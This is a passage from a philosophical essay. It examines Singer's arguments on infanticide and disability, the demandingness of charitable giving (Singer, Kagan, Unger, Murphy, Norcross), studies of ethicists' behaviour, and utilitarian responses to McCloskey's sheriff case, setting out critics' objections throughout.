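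The two views differ on haemophilia, an inherited condition in which blood does not clot normally. Singer accepts that most people with haemophilia find life well worth living. He imagines a couple who plan to have two children. Their first is healthy, and their second is a boy with haemophilia. Caring for him would prevent them from having a third child. Suppose, for illustration, that the boy's life would contain 80 units of happiness and a healthy child's 100, and that the choice affects nobody else.

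| Outcome | Total happiness |
|---|---|
| The boy lives and the parents have no other child | 80 |
| The boy dies and the parents have no other child | 0 |
| The boy dies and the parents have a healthy child | 100 |
| Another couple adopts the boy and the parents have a healthy child | 180 |

On the total view, killing the boy is an improvement only if no other couple would adopt him and his parents would then have a child they would not otherwise have. On the prior existence view, killing him is wrong because he loses a good life.

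Singer leaves open which view is right, and calls this the most difficult philosophical issue raised by such cases. Critics who report simply that he thinks parents should kill babies with haemophilia therefore misstate his position. But he does more than describe an implication of someone else's theory. In the third edition he says that replaceability is "an ethically acceptable option" for newborns and at earlier stages of life, and that treating newborns as replaceable would have considerable advantages. In that edition, the killings he defends meet these conditions:

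- The infant is not yet self-aware.
- Its parents do not want it to live.
- Nobody else is willing to adopt it.
- The killing would not do enough harm to others to outweigh the case for it.
- Either its life would be too miserable to be worth living, or the total view is correct and the parents would have another child with better prospects.

Disability affects Singer's argument through these conditions. He holds that no infant, disabled or not, has in itself as strong a claim to life as a self-aware being. Healthy babies are safer because their parents usually want them and other couples would usually adopt them. He also applies his remarks about infants to older children and adults whose mental age has always been that of an infant, but not to disabled people who are aware of their own lives and want to continue them.

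### Why Singer does not change his mind

Singer acknowledges that his conclusion conflicts with an almost universal conviction, but denies that this is "a ground for abandoning my position". He explains the conviction without assuming that it is true. Evolution has probably made us protective of small, helpless creatures, and he thinks a baby's appearance is no better a reason for special protection than a seal pup's white fur. He also notes that many societies, including ancient Greece and Rome, have practised infanticide, and he attributes the absolute ban in Western countries to Christianity.

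The historical evidence shows that the prohibition isn't universal, but societies have also disagreed about slavery, and few philosophers now take that as a reason to doubt that slavery is wrong. The evolutionary explanation is similarly limited, because evolution presumably made parents care about older children too, and Singer does not infer that older children's deaths matter less.

Singer's comparisons with accepted medical practice are harder to answer. Doctors already offer prenatal tests for haemophilia and Down syndrome, and many parents who end a pregnancy after such a test go on to have another child. Singer says these parents are treating fetuses as replaceable, and that the same reasoning cannot become monstrous when it is applied to a newborn a few weeks later. Before a direct test for haemophilia existed, some women who carried the gene aborted every male fetus, although about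 half would not have had the condition, and Singer observes that this caused no great outcry. The comparison persuades only people who accept these abortions because of what a fetus is. Someone who accepts them because a woman has authority over her own body can say that this reason no longer applies after birth.

Singer also argues that letting a baby die can be crueller than killing it. In the 1970s the British doctor John Lorber recommended withholding surgery from infants with the severest form of spina bifida, openly hoping that they would die soon. When he followed twenty-five untreated infants, fourteen were still alive after a month and seven after three months. Lorber still opposed active killing because he feared what governments might do with the power. Singer replies that once doctors have decided a baby should die, they should make the death quick and painless. This argument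 applies only where death is the aim, so it does not support killing a boy with haemophilia who would otherwise thrive.

### What Singer changed

McMahan (2025) writes in *Are animals* that Singer at first claimed only that animals without self-awareness are replaceable, but had recognised by 1985 that the claim must extend to humans at a similar mental level. That year Singer and his colleague Helga Kuhse published *Should the Baby Live?*, which argued that some severely disabled infants should be killed. They suggested that the law might give an infant the same right to life as other people only from twenty-eight days after birth. This period would end well before a baby becomes self-aware, and would give parents and doctors time to learn more about its condition.

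*Practical Ethics* is more tentative about the law. In 2011 Singer still discussed a full legal right to life beginning "perhaps a month" after birth. But he also saw some merit in applying the law of homicide from birth, because birth is the only sharp and easily understood line. He also suggested that people might act in everyday life as if every infant has a right to life, and keep his conclusion for when they are thinking philosophically.

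Some revisions made Singer's claims more exact. The Japanese commentary *P. シンガー『実践の倫理』第7章の安楽死論* records that in 1993 he narrowed his definition of euthanasia to killing for the sake of the person who dies. He also renamed the relevant section to cover infanticide as well as euthanasia. Killing the boy with haemophilia would be for the sake of his family and a future child, so it does not fit the new definition. The 2011 edition also adds "If we favour the total view" before the calculation in the haemophilia passage, which makes the passage harder to quote as a recommendation.

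Singer also came to think the line between persons and merely conscious beings is less sharp than he had thought. In a discussion hosted by the National Humanities Center (2011), he said that between the second and third editions he had come to acknowledge differences of degree, and he mentioned studies of scrub jays that seem to anticipate the future.

Singer's own summaries do not always make his position clear. In a Princeton FAQ reposted by Progress Pond, he confirms a quotation in which he says that killing a "defective" infant is not equivalent to killing a person and "Sometimes it is not wrong at all". He adds that the quotation misleads readers who do not know what he means by "person". The 2011 edition replaces "defective" with "disabled" but says "Very often" instead of "Sometimes". In an interview quoted in BioEdge's *Peter Singer*, he says that he defends only a lethal injection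 for severely disabled babies whose lives are too miserable to be worth living, and that parents should decide with their doctors, "never the state". That summary accurately describes the Tay-Sachs case but leaves out haemophilia.

Looking back over his career in *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, Singer (2025) still listed euthanasia for severely disabled newborns among the subjects on which he had developed views. By then he had given up preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy desires, for hedonistic utilitarianism, which aims at happiness. He granted that the third edition had awkwardly combined elements of both, and that McMahan had shown the difficulties this caused.

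### Philosophers with similar premises

One of those difficulties is that older children and adults may be replaceable too. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why a new person's satisfied desires could not make up for an existing person's frustrated desire to live. Singer answered that creating a desire and then satisfying it is like taking on a debt and repaying it, which leaves nobody better off.

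McMahan thinks this answer fails. Everyone dies with some desires unsatisfied, so if new desires can only count against creating someone, having children is wrong unless the happiness in their lives can outweigh their frustrated desires. But if it can, the happiness of enough new people could also outweigh one adult's desire to live. Singer's theory then implies either that having children is wrong or that people are, in principle, replaceable too.

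McMahan proposes a different basis for treating infants and adults differently. He argues that the strength of an individual's interest in a future good depends on how good it would be and how closely the individual is connected psychologically to the later self who would enjoy it. If, to simplify, we multiply the two, a baby whose future is worth 100 but whose connection to it is 0.02 has an interest of 2. An adult whose remaining life is worth 50 and whose connection to it is 0.9 has an interest of 45. McMahan also includes moral constraints against killing, which are stronger for beings with greater psychological capacities.

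These claims lead him to accept a limited form of replaceability. A newborn's interest in living is a stronger reason not to kill it than Singer recognises, but the reason to create a better-off child can outweigh it when only one of them can live. He mainly has in mind infants with conditions that would make their lives unusually short or poor. In *Infanticide* (2007), McMahan was reluctant to accept such conclusions, but argued that common beliefs about abortion and animals make them hard to avoid. A premature baby may be less developed than a fetus late in pregnancy, so someone who permits late abortion for a serious reason needs to explain why the same reason could never justify infanticide.

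In *After-Birth Abortion* (2012), Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva went further than Singer, arguing that killing a newborn should be permissible wherever abortion is, including when the baby is healthy and its family would find it a burden. They also rejected adoption as a general alternative, saying that giving up a child can harm the mother more than its death would. The paper drew public outrage and death threats. Giubilini and Minerva replied that it was a theoretical argument for other philosophers, not a proposed law, and the journal's editor defended publishing it. Many opponents of abortion agreed that birth makes no moral difference, but concluded that abortion was wrong too.

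### The case made by disability critics

Harriet McBryde Johnson, a South Carolina lawyer born with a muscle-wasting disease, debated Singer at Princeton in 2002. In *Unspeakable Conversations* (2003), her account of their meetings, she denied that disabled people are worse off in any meaningful sense. She argued that too many other things affect how a life goes, and that people living within constraints nobody would choose still find pleasures and satisfactions, including some that others do not share. She also wrote that Singer's proposals would have allowed her parents to kill her as a newborn.

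Her argument challenges the prediction that replacement depends on. A doctor can predict that a child will have difficulty walking, but that does not show that the child will be less happy than a sibling who does not yet exist. The parents would also be choosing when they know the condition mainly as a diagnosis, before they have lived with the child.

Singer replies to such critics with the example of thalidomide, a drug that caused many children to be born without arms or legs when pregnant women took it. He argues that if limbs made no difference to how well a life is likely to go, there would have been no reason to withdraw the drug or compensate the families. In his view, believing that it is better to have limbs does not imply disrespect for people who lack them. He insists that disabled people's interests count equally. He says he wants parents to have a choice, and is not suggesting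 that severely disabled infants ought not to survive.

The thalidomide example is good evidence that we should prevent disabilities when we can, but weak support for killing a baby who has one. A parent can hope for a child with limbs and still think, once the baby is born without them, that this child's life matters as much as any other. The hostile New Compass essay *Peter Singer and Eugenics* also objects that Singer leaves "severe disability" vague and defends infanticide in many cases that involve no pain. The haemophilia example supports part of this objection, because the argument there compares two good lives, and a much milder condition could change the result.

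Alford argues in *The Discordant Singer* that Singer's treatment of disability is inconsistent with his work on global poverty, where he asks the rich to do far more for people in need. Crary objects to the comparison between cognitively disabled people and animals, which people have long used to urge others to subordinate, abuse and kill disabled people. Tooley and Singer make the comparison partly to argue for better treatment of animals. But its history is a reason to worry about how people would use their argument, even if it can't show that a premise is false.

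### Whether cognitive capacity is the right test

Other critics reject the assumption that a being's present mental abilities determine how wrong it is to kill it. Patrick Lee and Robert George argue that a human being has a rational nature from the beginning, long before it can reason. Singer replies that an embryo has only the genetic coding that will later produce reason, and asks why that coding should count for more than a dog's present awareness of its life.

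Don Marquis, in *Why Abortion Is Immoral* (1989), avoids that reply by arguing that killing an adult is wrong because the victim loses a valuable future. A healthy baby also has such a future, usually a longer one, whether or not the baby can think about it. This explains the common judgment that infanticide is wrong without appealing to species or appearance. Singer would object that contraception also prevents a valuable future, although Marquis can say that before conception no individual exists to lose one. McMahan objects more persuasively, granting that the baby loses a great deal but holding that its psychological connection to that future is too weak for the loss to count fully.

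That reply conflicts with our ordinary view that helpless people need more protection because they cannot defend themselves or speak up for their interests. On Tooley's, Singer's and McMahan's accounts, the limited mental capacities that leave a baby helpless also weaken its claim not to be killed.

### The safeguards that remain

Singer would restore much of the protection for other reasons. He writes, "We should put very strict conditions on permissible infanticide", but he thinks these should depend more on how infanticide affects others than on the wrong done to the infant. Killing a baby whose parents love it would be a terrible loss to them, and killing one whom others would adopt would waste a good life. Most newborns would therefore be as safe under his proposals as they are now.

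The safeguards are much weaker for a baby whom nobody wants. If Bentham is right, killing a newborn doesn't make others fear for their own lives, which is a usual reason against killing. If the baby has no parents or prospective adopters, nobody would grieve either. On the prior existence view, the happiness ahead of it would still be a reason to let it live, but on the total view creating another child could make up for that loss. The ordinary prohibition on killing protects such a baby whether or not anyone else cares about it.

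## Singer and Kagan on how much we must give

Everyone with money to spare decides how much of it to give away, whereas few people ever have to decide whether a newborn lives. Singer and two American philosophers, Shelly Kagan and Peter Unger, have argued that we are not permitted to spend most of our income on ourselves, our families and our projects. Most people think that we are, and that large gifts to strangers are generous but optional.

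### Singer's argument

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, wrote about nine million refugees from East Bengal, now Bangladesh. Keeping them alive for a year would cost about £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
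3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving money, and can do so without such a sacrifice.
4. So they ought to give the money.

A sacrifice of comparable importance could mean causing something equally bad, giving up an equal good, or doing something wrong in itself. The last leaves room for rights and prohibitions, so non-utilitarians can accept the argument too.

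The second premise is the strong version of Singer's principle. In his moderate version, we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He gives the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little compared with a child's death.

Under the strong version, we should give until giving more would cause us and our dependants as much suffering as it would relieve. Singer believes this version is correct, and accepts that it would leave a donor living much like a Bengali refugee. The moderate version requires us to give up only what has no moral significance, such as new clothes bought to look well dressed. He thinks even this might end the consumer society. In a later postscript, he conceded to the philosopher John Arthur that someone could reasonably think fashionable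 clothes morally significant, which makes the moderate version too easy to avoid.

Neither version gives weight to distance or to the number of other people who could help. Singer says that a child ten yards away has no greater claim than one ten thousand miles away, although we may know better how to help the nearer child. The passer-by still has to wade in even if other people around the pond are doing nothing.

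Singer recognises that his conclusion would turn much of what we call charity into duty. He replies that how people actually judge "has nothing to do with the validity of my conclusion". Drawing on the philosopher J. O. Urmson, he suggests that people hold the ordinary view because a society needs its members not to kill or rob each other, but can survive if they ignore strangers abroad. Yet Singer relies on how people judge when he uses their reaction to the child drowning in the pond to make his principle attractive, while discounting their reaction to the person who buys new clothes.

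The pond is also a single emergency. A passer-by who ruins one suit has lost little, but someone who passed a drowning child every hour would have to give up her job, her friendships and most of her sleep to save them all. Many people are sure she must make the first rescue but unsure about the thousandth. Singer's principle requires us to compare each new sacrifice with the next life, so it never allows a person to stop because of what she has already done. The utilitarianism.net *Study Guide* to his essay lists this repeated demand among the main objections.

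### What the strong version would cost one donor

The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates in *Our Top Charities* (2025) that its four recommended programmes save a life for $3,500 to $5,500 on average. The $5,500 figure is for nets that protect people from malarial mosquitoes. Suppose Anna has $60,000 a year after tax and gives to the net programme.

We need a common scale to compare Anna's losses with other people's gains. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, recently set a minimum standard for its global health spending. Each dollar should do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000, or buy healthy life at $100 a year. If each child saved gains 55 healthy years, the nets cost $100 per healthy year and just meet the standard. Suppose also that a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. The last column of the table gives her loss in units of the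 value of one dollar to someone who earns $50,000.

| Anna keeps | She has given | Lives saved | Cost to her of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| $50,000 | $10,000 | 1.8 | 1 |
| $25,000 | $35,000 | 6.4 | 2 |
| $10,000 | $50,000 | 9.1 | 5 |
| $50 | $59,950 | 10.9 | 1,000 |

The next dollar does 1,000 units of good for other people, and Anna's loss from giving it equals that only when she has $50 left for the year. Nobody in a rich country could live on that. In practice she would have to stop when giving more would damage her health or ability to earn, because she would then have less to give in later years.

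This result does not depend much on the exact figures. If saving a life cost ten times as much, Anna would stop at $500. If the value of a dollar quadrupled each time her income halved, she would stop at about $1,600. Her gifts would also not use up the opportunities to help. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) estimates that the programmes GiveWell funded that year will save about 86,000 lives, while more than four million young children die annually in low- and middle-income countries.

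On the moderate version, how much Anna should give depends on what she buys. If she spends $12,000 a year on things she herself thinks have no moral significance, she should give that amount, which would save about two lives a year.

### How Kagan and Unger defend the demand

In *The limits of morality*, Kagan (1989) accepts that we all fail to meet morality's demands and that few of us believe it demands so much. He writes, "The claim is deeply counterintuitive. But it is true."

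Kagan's target is the moderate, who thinks that we may often do less than the best but may not harm people to bring about the best. He argues that the permission to do less has to rest on what we would sacrifice by doing more. Eriksson (1991), in a Swedish discussion of the book, asks why, if losing my savings would excuse me from saving a stranger's life, it would not also excuse me for killing a stranger to keep my savings. Hardly any moderate would accept that excuse for killing.

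The moderate can answer that killing is wrong in a way that failing to save is not. Kagan therefore argues separately that no coherent constraint against harming people can be defended. His case against the permission is only as strong as that argument. A reader who is surer that killing is wrong than of any claim in Kagan's book can keep both the constraint and the permission.

Kagan also considers the reply that people naturally care most about their own lives, so morality must allow for this. He answers that we care less about strangers partly because our beliefs about their suffering are pale. If we grasped it as vividly as our own, we would be more willing to help. This is plausible for famine victims we never meet, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since nurses and aid workers see suffering every day and still put their own children first.

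Unger (1996), in *Living high and letting die*, concentrates on debunking our lenient reaction to people who do not give. He compares two cases. In the first, a driver finds a man who badly cut his leg while trespassing. Taking him to hospital would save the leg, but his blood would do over $5,000 of damage to the seats of the driver's vintage car, so the driver leaves him. In the second, someone throws away a letter from UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, although a gift of $100 would save more than thirty children. Most people condemn the driver much more severely, even though he saves more money by refusing and only a leg is at stake.

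Unger thinks this difference comes from psychological habits that have nothing to do with our basic moral values. The injured man is conspicuous, while the children are out of sight. There are also so many children in need that helping thirty can feel futile. Unger calls his approach liberationism because it frees our values from distorted reactions to cases. He rejects preservationism, the view that we should more or less accept these reactions and look for principles that fit them.

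The UNICEF case uses a price of about $3 a life, roughly a thousandth of GiveWell's lowest estimate. Correcting the price weakens the contrast but does not remove it, since about the same amount of money would then save either a stranger's leg or a child's life. A more serious difficulty is that we could make our judgments consistent by changing either one. Someone persuaded that the cases are alike could decide that the driver did nothing very wrong. Unger needs a reason to trust the harsh reaction over the lenient one, and his is that conspicuous need brings out our real values. A preservationist will say that the lenient reaction expresses a real value too, namely that our lives are our own to lead.

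In his last chapter, Unger argues that the standards for calling an act wrong vary with the conversation. Feldman (1998), in *Review of Peter Unger, Living High and Letting Die*, points out that on this account it is correct, in ordinary conversation, to say that we have no obligation to distant children. Feldman considers several ways to avoid the conflict with Unger's earlier chapters and concludes that none works.

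### The demandingness objection

Critics say a theory that demands this much of people must be false. The utilitarianism.net chapter *The Demandingness Objection* presents a reply by the philosopher David Sobel. In his example, Sally will die unless she gets one of Joe's two healthy kidneys, and Joe could live a decent but reduced life with the other. The critic says requiring Joe to give up a kidney is too demanding. But if morality lets Joe refuse, Sally suffers a much larger loss. Sobel concludes that the critic must already think the losses a theory requires matter more than the losses it permits, which utilitarians deny.

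The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* resists this reply. It argues that how demanding a duty is depends only on its effects on the person who has it, and nobody is asking Sally to do anything. That seems right about what "demanding" means, but it does not explain why Joe's loss should carry more moral weight than Sally's, so the critic still needs an independent defence of the permission.

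In a 1973 critique of utilitarianism, Bernard Williams argued that people act from projects and commitments that give their lives meaning. A person who drops these whenever a calculation favours something else loses his integrity, by which Williams meant the connection between his actions and his convictions. One of his examples is George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and needs work. If George turns down a job developing them, a keener chemist will take it and the weapons will arrive sooner. Utilitarianism implies that George should accept, and it treats his opposition as just one factor in the calculation.

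Williams's argument protects a few central commitments much better than it protects ordinary spending. It might allow a violinist to keep her violin and the hours she practises, but it gives her no reason to buy a second car. Kagan could add that the people she fails to save also have projects, and lose all of them when they die. Williams would answer that this calculation is still made from no particular person's point of view, and that the violinist has to decide how to live from her own.

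Liam Murphy's *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) limits the demand in another way. Murphy holds that each of us need only do what would be our fair share if everyone did theirs. If relief work needed $300 billion a year and a billion people could afford to contribute equally, Anna would owe $300 a year, and she would owe no more if others refused to pay.

Singer had discussed an early version of this argument in 1972. The argument was that he need give only £5, because £5 from everyone in his position would be enough for the refugees. He replied that this follows only if everyone else does give, and they won't. In the pond case, if two children are drowning and the only other adult walks away, Murphy's limit seems to require the remaining adult to rescue only one child, since that would be a fair share. Almost nobody thinks the adult may leave the second child. Murphy is right that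 it is unfair for Anna to have to make up for other people's neglect. That gives her a complaint against them, but the child who needs the net has not treated her unfairly.

Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, drops the idea that morality makes demands. He prefers a scalar view, which ranks actions from better to worse without dividing them into right and wrong. He still calls it "perfectly respectable" for a utilitarian to insist that morality is very demanding, and notes that common sense was once wrong about the status of women.

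He argues for it by supposing that people must give 10 percent of their income. Moving from 9 to 10 percent then turns a wrong act into a right one, while moving from 11 to 12 percent only makes a good act slightly better. If each step is worth $5,000, both help the poor equally, so a utilitarian with time to persuade only one of the two donors should not care which one. Any threshold, including the maximum, seems arbitrary.

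On Norcross's scalar view, Anna does nothing wrong by going out to dinner, but it would still be better to buy nets, and she has more moral reason to do so. The view also rules out fundamental wrongdoing in every other case. A surgeon who kills a patient out of malice does something much worse than the alternatives, but does not, at the fundamental level, breach a duty. Many people will find that a serious drawback, even if they welcome a more relaxed view of charity. Kagan, in *Is Norcross Right about Right?*, finds the arguments against traditional thresholds unpersuasive.

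### What Singer asks of the public

In *The Life You Can Save* (2009), Singer proposed a public standard of giving roughly 5 percent of income for financially comfortable people, and more for the very rich. By this standard, Anna would give $3,000 a year, enough to save about one life every two years. The strong version of his principle would require her to save nearly eleven lives every year.

Singer did not withdraw the strong version. He advocated the lower standard because people who hear an extreme demand may give nothing, so we should ask for the level that will raise the most in total. Suppose a hundred people like Anna are asked for half their income and one agrees, which raises $30,000. If they are asked for 5 percent instead and twenty agree, they raise $60,000.

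Singer had been more doubtful about such reasoning in 1972. Sidgwick and Urmson had argued that a moral code should not ask too much of ordinary people, in case they stop obeying it altogether. Singer replied that what people are willing to do depends on what others expect, and gave the example of a society with low expectations that regards a rich man who gives 5 percent as most generous. He also said that these considerations are relevant only to what we should require of others, "and not to what we ourselves ought to do". His later standard is compatible with that distinction, but under it he asks the public for far less than he thinks they owe.

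Singer also wrote in 1972 that taking his conclusion seriously means acting on it, and that a philosopher can at least make a start. He has said in interviews that he gives away about a third of his income, far more than most people give but well short of what the strong version requires. Others who accept much of his argument give a fixed share of their income. The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten, for example, gives 10 percent, in line with a well-known pledge, and otherwise tries not to worry about it.

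### How ethicists behave

In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) compared the views and behaviour of 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments in five US states. They asked about eight issues, including charitable giving, vegetarianism, voting and organ donation, and compared answers on some of these with direct evidence of behaviour. Ethicists expressed somewhat stricter views, but did not behave significantly better than both comparison groups on any issue.

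The results for meat show the pattern clearly:

| Group | Rated regularly eating mammals as morally bad | Ate mammal meat at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% |

Ethicists were 41 percentage points more likely than professors outside philosophy to condemn eating mammals, but only 8 points less likely to have recently eaten one. The differences in what people ate were not statistically significant. The table does not prove that many individuals were inconsistent, because the 60 percent of ethicists who condemned eating mammals and the 37 percent who had recently eaten one could in principle be different people.

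The 2011 draft, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, reports a weaker link between expressed views and behaviour on charity among ethicists than among either comparison group, though on voting the link was strongest among ethicists. The researchers promised some of the professors a $10 donation to a charity of their choice if they returned the questionnaire. *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Role of the Philosopher* reports that this made other philosophers more likely to reply but apparently had no effect on ethicists. The test is limited, because $10 is a small sum and people may ignore a questionnaire for many reasons.

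Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. They too found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues. The exception was eating meat, which ethicists judged more strictly and reported doing less. Both studies rely heavily on what professors said about themselves, and neither shows how studying ethics affects a person. Experiments that assign students to an ethics class can test that more directly.

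### Weak will or a surviving intuition

Singer and Kagan gave up a permission that most people take for granted, but Singer's own life changed much less than his theory did. The intuition behind the permission may have survived and still guide what he does, or he may have stopped believing in the permission but, like most people, be too weak-willed to live without it.

The amount someone gives cannot settle whether she thinks she may keep the rest, because she wants her income either way. Singer made this point in 1972, writing that most people are self-interested to some degree and that few will do everything they ought to do. What people say about their conduct is better evidence. Someone who keeps most of her money still accepts the permission to do so if she thinks this is fine, but not if she thinks she is doing wrong.

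By that test, many ethicists probably never gave it up. A professor can think people should give to charity without accepting a principle as extreme as Singer's, so a modest donation need not conflict with her views. Habit or weakness of will better explains why some condemn eating meat but eat it anyway.

Kagan asserts that morality demands so much, and in the same passage he calls the claim deeply counterintuitive. He evidently still feels the intuition against it somewhat, but he no longer treats it as a good reason to reject the claim.

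## Killing an innocent person to save more, and telling the truth to a murderer

Many of the philosophers who gave up intuitions in the earlier cases were utilitarians. Utilitarianism itself might make people unusually willing to override their judgments about cases. Or systematizing might do so under any theory, because it replaces many separate judgments with a few general principles. Immanuel Kant's ethics helps to distinguish these explanations, because Kant denied that good results can justify wronging someone but also tried to derive morality from very few principles. Critics asked utilitarians whether a sheriff should kill an innocent person to save more people, and they asked Kant whether someone should tell the truth to a murderer at the door.

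### The sheriff and the innocent man

The philosopher H. J. McCloskey imagined a small town where riots are about to kill hundreds of people. The sheriff can prevent the deaths only by framing and executing an innocent man.

Utilitarians can reply, much as they do about the surgeon, that someone might uncover the fraud and the town would then stop trusting its courts. They can add that the man's death is certain, whereas the riot is only probable. McCloskey amended the case to rule out the first reply, giving the sheriff excellent evidence that nobody will find out. A critic can rule out the second by making the riot as certain as the argument requires.

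McCloskey wrote in 1963 that, as far as he knew, J. J. C. Smart was the only contemporary utilitarian who was happy to accept the result. In *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Smart objected to the word "happy" because it made him look "a most reprehensible person". He disliked the implication and hoped that no such case would ever arise, but he agreed that a consistent utilitarian must admit that he could face circumstances in which he ought to be unjust.

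Smart was more confident when he published the first version of his essay in 1961. Where utilitarianism conflicted with ordinary moral feeling, his attitude was "so much the worse for the common moral consciousness". He reasoned that if the purpose of morality is to promote general happiness, we should discount any feeling that interferes with that purpose, since it probably comes from our childhood training. By 1973 he had noticed that this argument also counts against utilitarianism, because a person's approval of its general principle may come from childhood training too.

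Smart also considered a comparison with science, where observations are usually more secure than the theories they test. But he saw no reason why a feeling about one case should be more secure than a feeling about a general principle. He was inclined to test his reactions by his principle, but he sometimes felt that he should test the principle by his reactions, and McCloskey's example strengthened that feeling.

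Smart accepted the verdict partly because anyone who says the sheriff must not frame the man has to let hundreds of people die painfully. He considered a compromise in the style of W. D. Ross, who held that we have several basic duties and must weigh them against each other in each case. But Smart doubted that anyone could weigh a serious injustice against hundreds of deaths, since he himself felt pulled sometimes one way and sometimes the other. He wrote that perhaps no ethical theory could satisfy all of one person's attitudes.

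Smart applied the same reasoning on a much larger scale. He thought it would be right to cause tens of millions of deaths today if we knew that this was the only way to save hundreds of millions of people from death and greater misery later. He compared this to a commander who sacrifices a patrol to save a company. But he added that nobody could know this, and that anyone who made huge sacrifices for such an uncertain future would have to be mad. Accepting the conclusion therefore committed him to very little in practice, much as Tännsjö could accept the repugnant conclusion without changing what he did.

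The episode gave philosophers the verb "outsmart", which Dennett (1987) includes in *The Philosophical Lexicon*, a joke dictionary that turns philosophers' surnames into ordinary words. To outsmart an opponent is to embrace the conclusion of their reductio ad absurdum, an argument that tries to refute a view by deriving something absurd from it. The sample sentence ends, "I agreed that it was sometimes just to hang an innocent man." This misstates Smart's position slightly, because he thought that the hanging would be unjust and that the sheriff should do it anyway. Philosophy Now's obituary, *JJC Smart 1920 2012*, traces the joke to Smart's surprising readiness to give up his opinions, though his own account of the sheriff suggests that he found this opinion harder to give up.

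### Ways to avoid full acceptance

Rule utilitarians revise utilitarianism to keep the intuition that the sheriff must not frame an innocent person. They hold that an act is right if it follows the rules that would do the most good if people generally accepted them. The sheriff must not frame anyone, because a rule that let officials frame innocent people whenever it seemed useful would be disastrous.

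McCloskey argued that the change isn't enough, because an unjust system of punishment might turn out to be more useful than a just one. Another difficulty is that we can always improve a rule by adding exceptions. "Never frame the innocent, unless this will certainly save hundreds of lives and nobody will ever know" seems to do more good than the plain ban, and it permits what the sheriff does. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker replies that we should judge a rule partly by the burden of teaching it to nearly everyone in each new generation. People would misapply a rule with such an exception, and would trust each other less if they knew others accepted it. But Hooker also includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules, and hundreds of deaths may count as a disaster.

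In his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Williams argues that the more a utilitarian relies on rules or habits of character to avoid unwelcome verdicts, the less utilitarian reason there is to hold the view. A rule utilitarian who sees that breaking the rule would do more good this time needs to explain why she should still follow it. Hooker answers that his theory fits our considered judgments better than its rivals do. He therefore lets judgments about cases help decide which theory to accept, which Smart refused to do in 1961.

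R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), kept the utilitarian principle and distinguished two levels of thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles learned in childhood and feel guilty if they break them. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and to settle conflicts between them. Hare imagined an archangel with complete knowledge and no bias, who could do all his thinking at the critical level. He argued that humans have too little time and information to do this and deceive themselves too easily, so they should mostly stay at the intuitive level.

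For example, suppose that over many years a hundred sheriffs each become convinced that framing someone will prevent a massacre. One is right and would save 200 lives, but the other 99 are wrong and would each cause ten deaths. If they all frame someone, they save 200 people and cause 990 deaths. If they all refuse, 790 more people survive, so utilitarians should raise sheriffs who would never consider framing anyone.

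The one sheriff who is right is still a problem, because his training makes him refuse and 200 people die whom he could have saved. Hare would not blame him, and would say that our intuitions suit the situations we are likely to meet, so a far-fetched story is a poor test of them. But an archangel who knew all the facts would frame the man. Hare keeps the intuition against framing only as a useful habit, and accepts McCloskey's verdict at the critical level. Williams later objected that the two levels don't fit together in one person's mind, because a sheriff who believes his horror at framing people is only a useful device will find it hard to keep feeling it in the way that makes it useful.

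Smart had made a similar point on a smaller scale. He wrote that we would rightly fear a man who could bring himself to hang an innocent person, because he would also be dangerous when tempted to act selfishly. A utilitarian could therefore prefer to be too squeamish to hang an innocent person even when it would be right by utilitarian standards, and to live among people who are squeamish too.

Rosenqvist (2020), in *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*, argues that people who consider objections to utilitarianism sometimes carry out the wrong thought experiment without noticing. On this account, a reader who agrees that nobody will find out may still picture an ordinary sheriff taking an ordinary risk. Her horror is then a correct response to what she pictured, but it isn't evidence about the case McCloskey described. This is plausible for some readers, but carelessness doesn't adequately explain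 why many philosophers who have thought about the amended case for years still think framing the man would be wrong.

### Acts that are right only if they stay secret

McCloskey's amended case depends on secrecy, and utilitarians have disagreed about how openly to admit this. The philosopher Richard Brandt described a utilitarian Frenchman living in wartime England, where the government has asked people to keep their homes at 50°F to save fuel. The Frenchman reasons that almost everyone will comply, so he can heat his home to 70°F without doing any harm. Smart agrees that the Frenchman ought to do this, provided nobody finds out, but adds that if people do find out, they should condemn and punish him.

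Smart then asks what the Frenchman should do if everyone else were a utilitarian too. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,001 people each gain 11 units of comfort by ignoring the limit, and that the damage is *n*² units when *n* people ignore it. The best outcome is for five or six people to do so, but nobody knows which five or six. If each person ignores the limit with probability *p*, the expected net benefit is

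11 × 1,001*p* − (1,001*p*(1 − *p*) + 1,001²*p*²),

where the part in brackets is the expected damage. This is greatest when *p* is 0.005. Each person should therefore take a 1 in 200 chance of ignoring the limit, perhaps by drawing a numbered ticket. Smart expected the right probability in real cases to be so close to zero that a utilitarian would simply obey. The Frenchman can heat his home with a clear conscience only because his neighbours aren't utilitarians.

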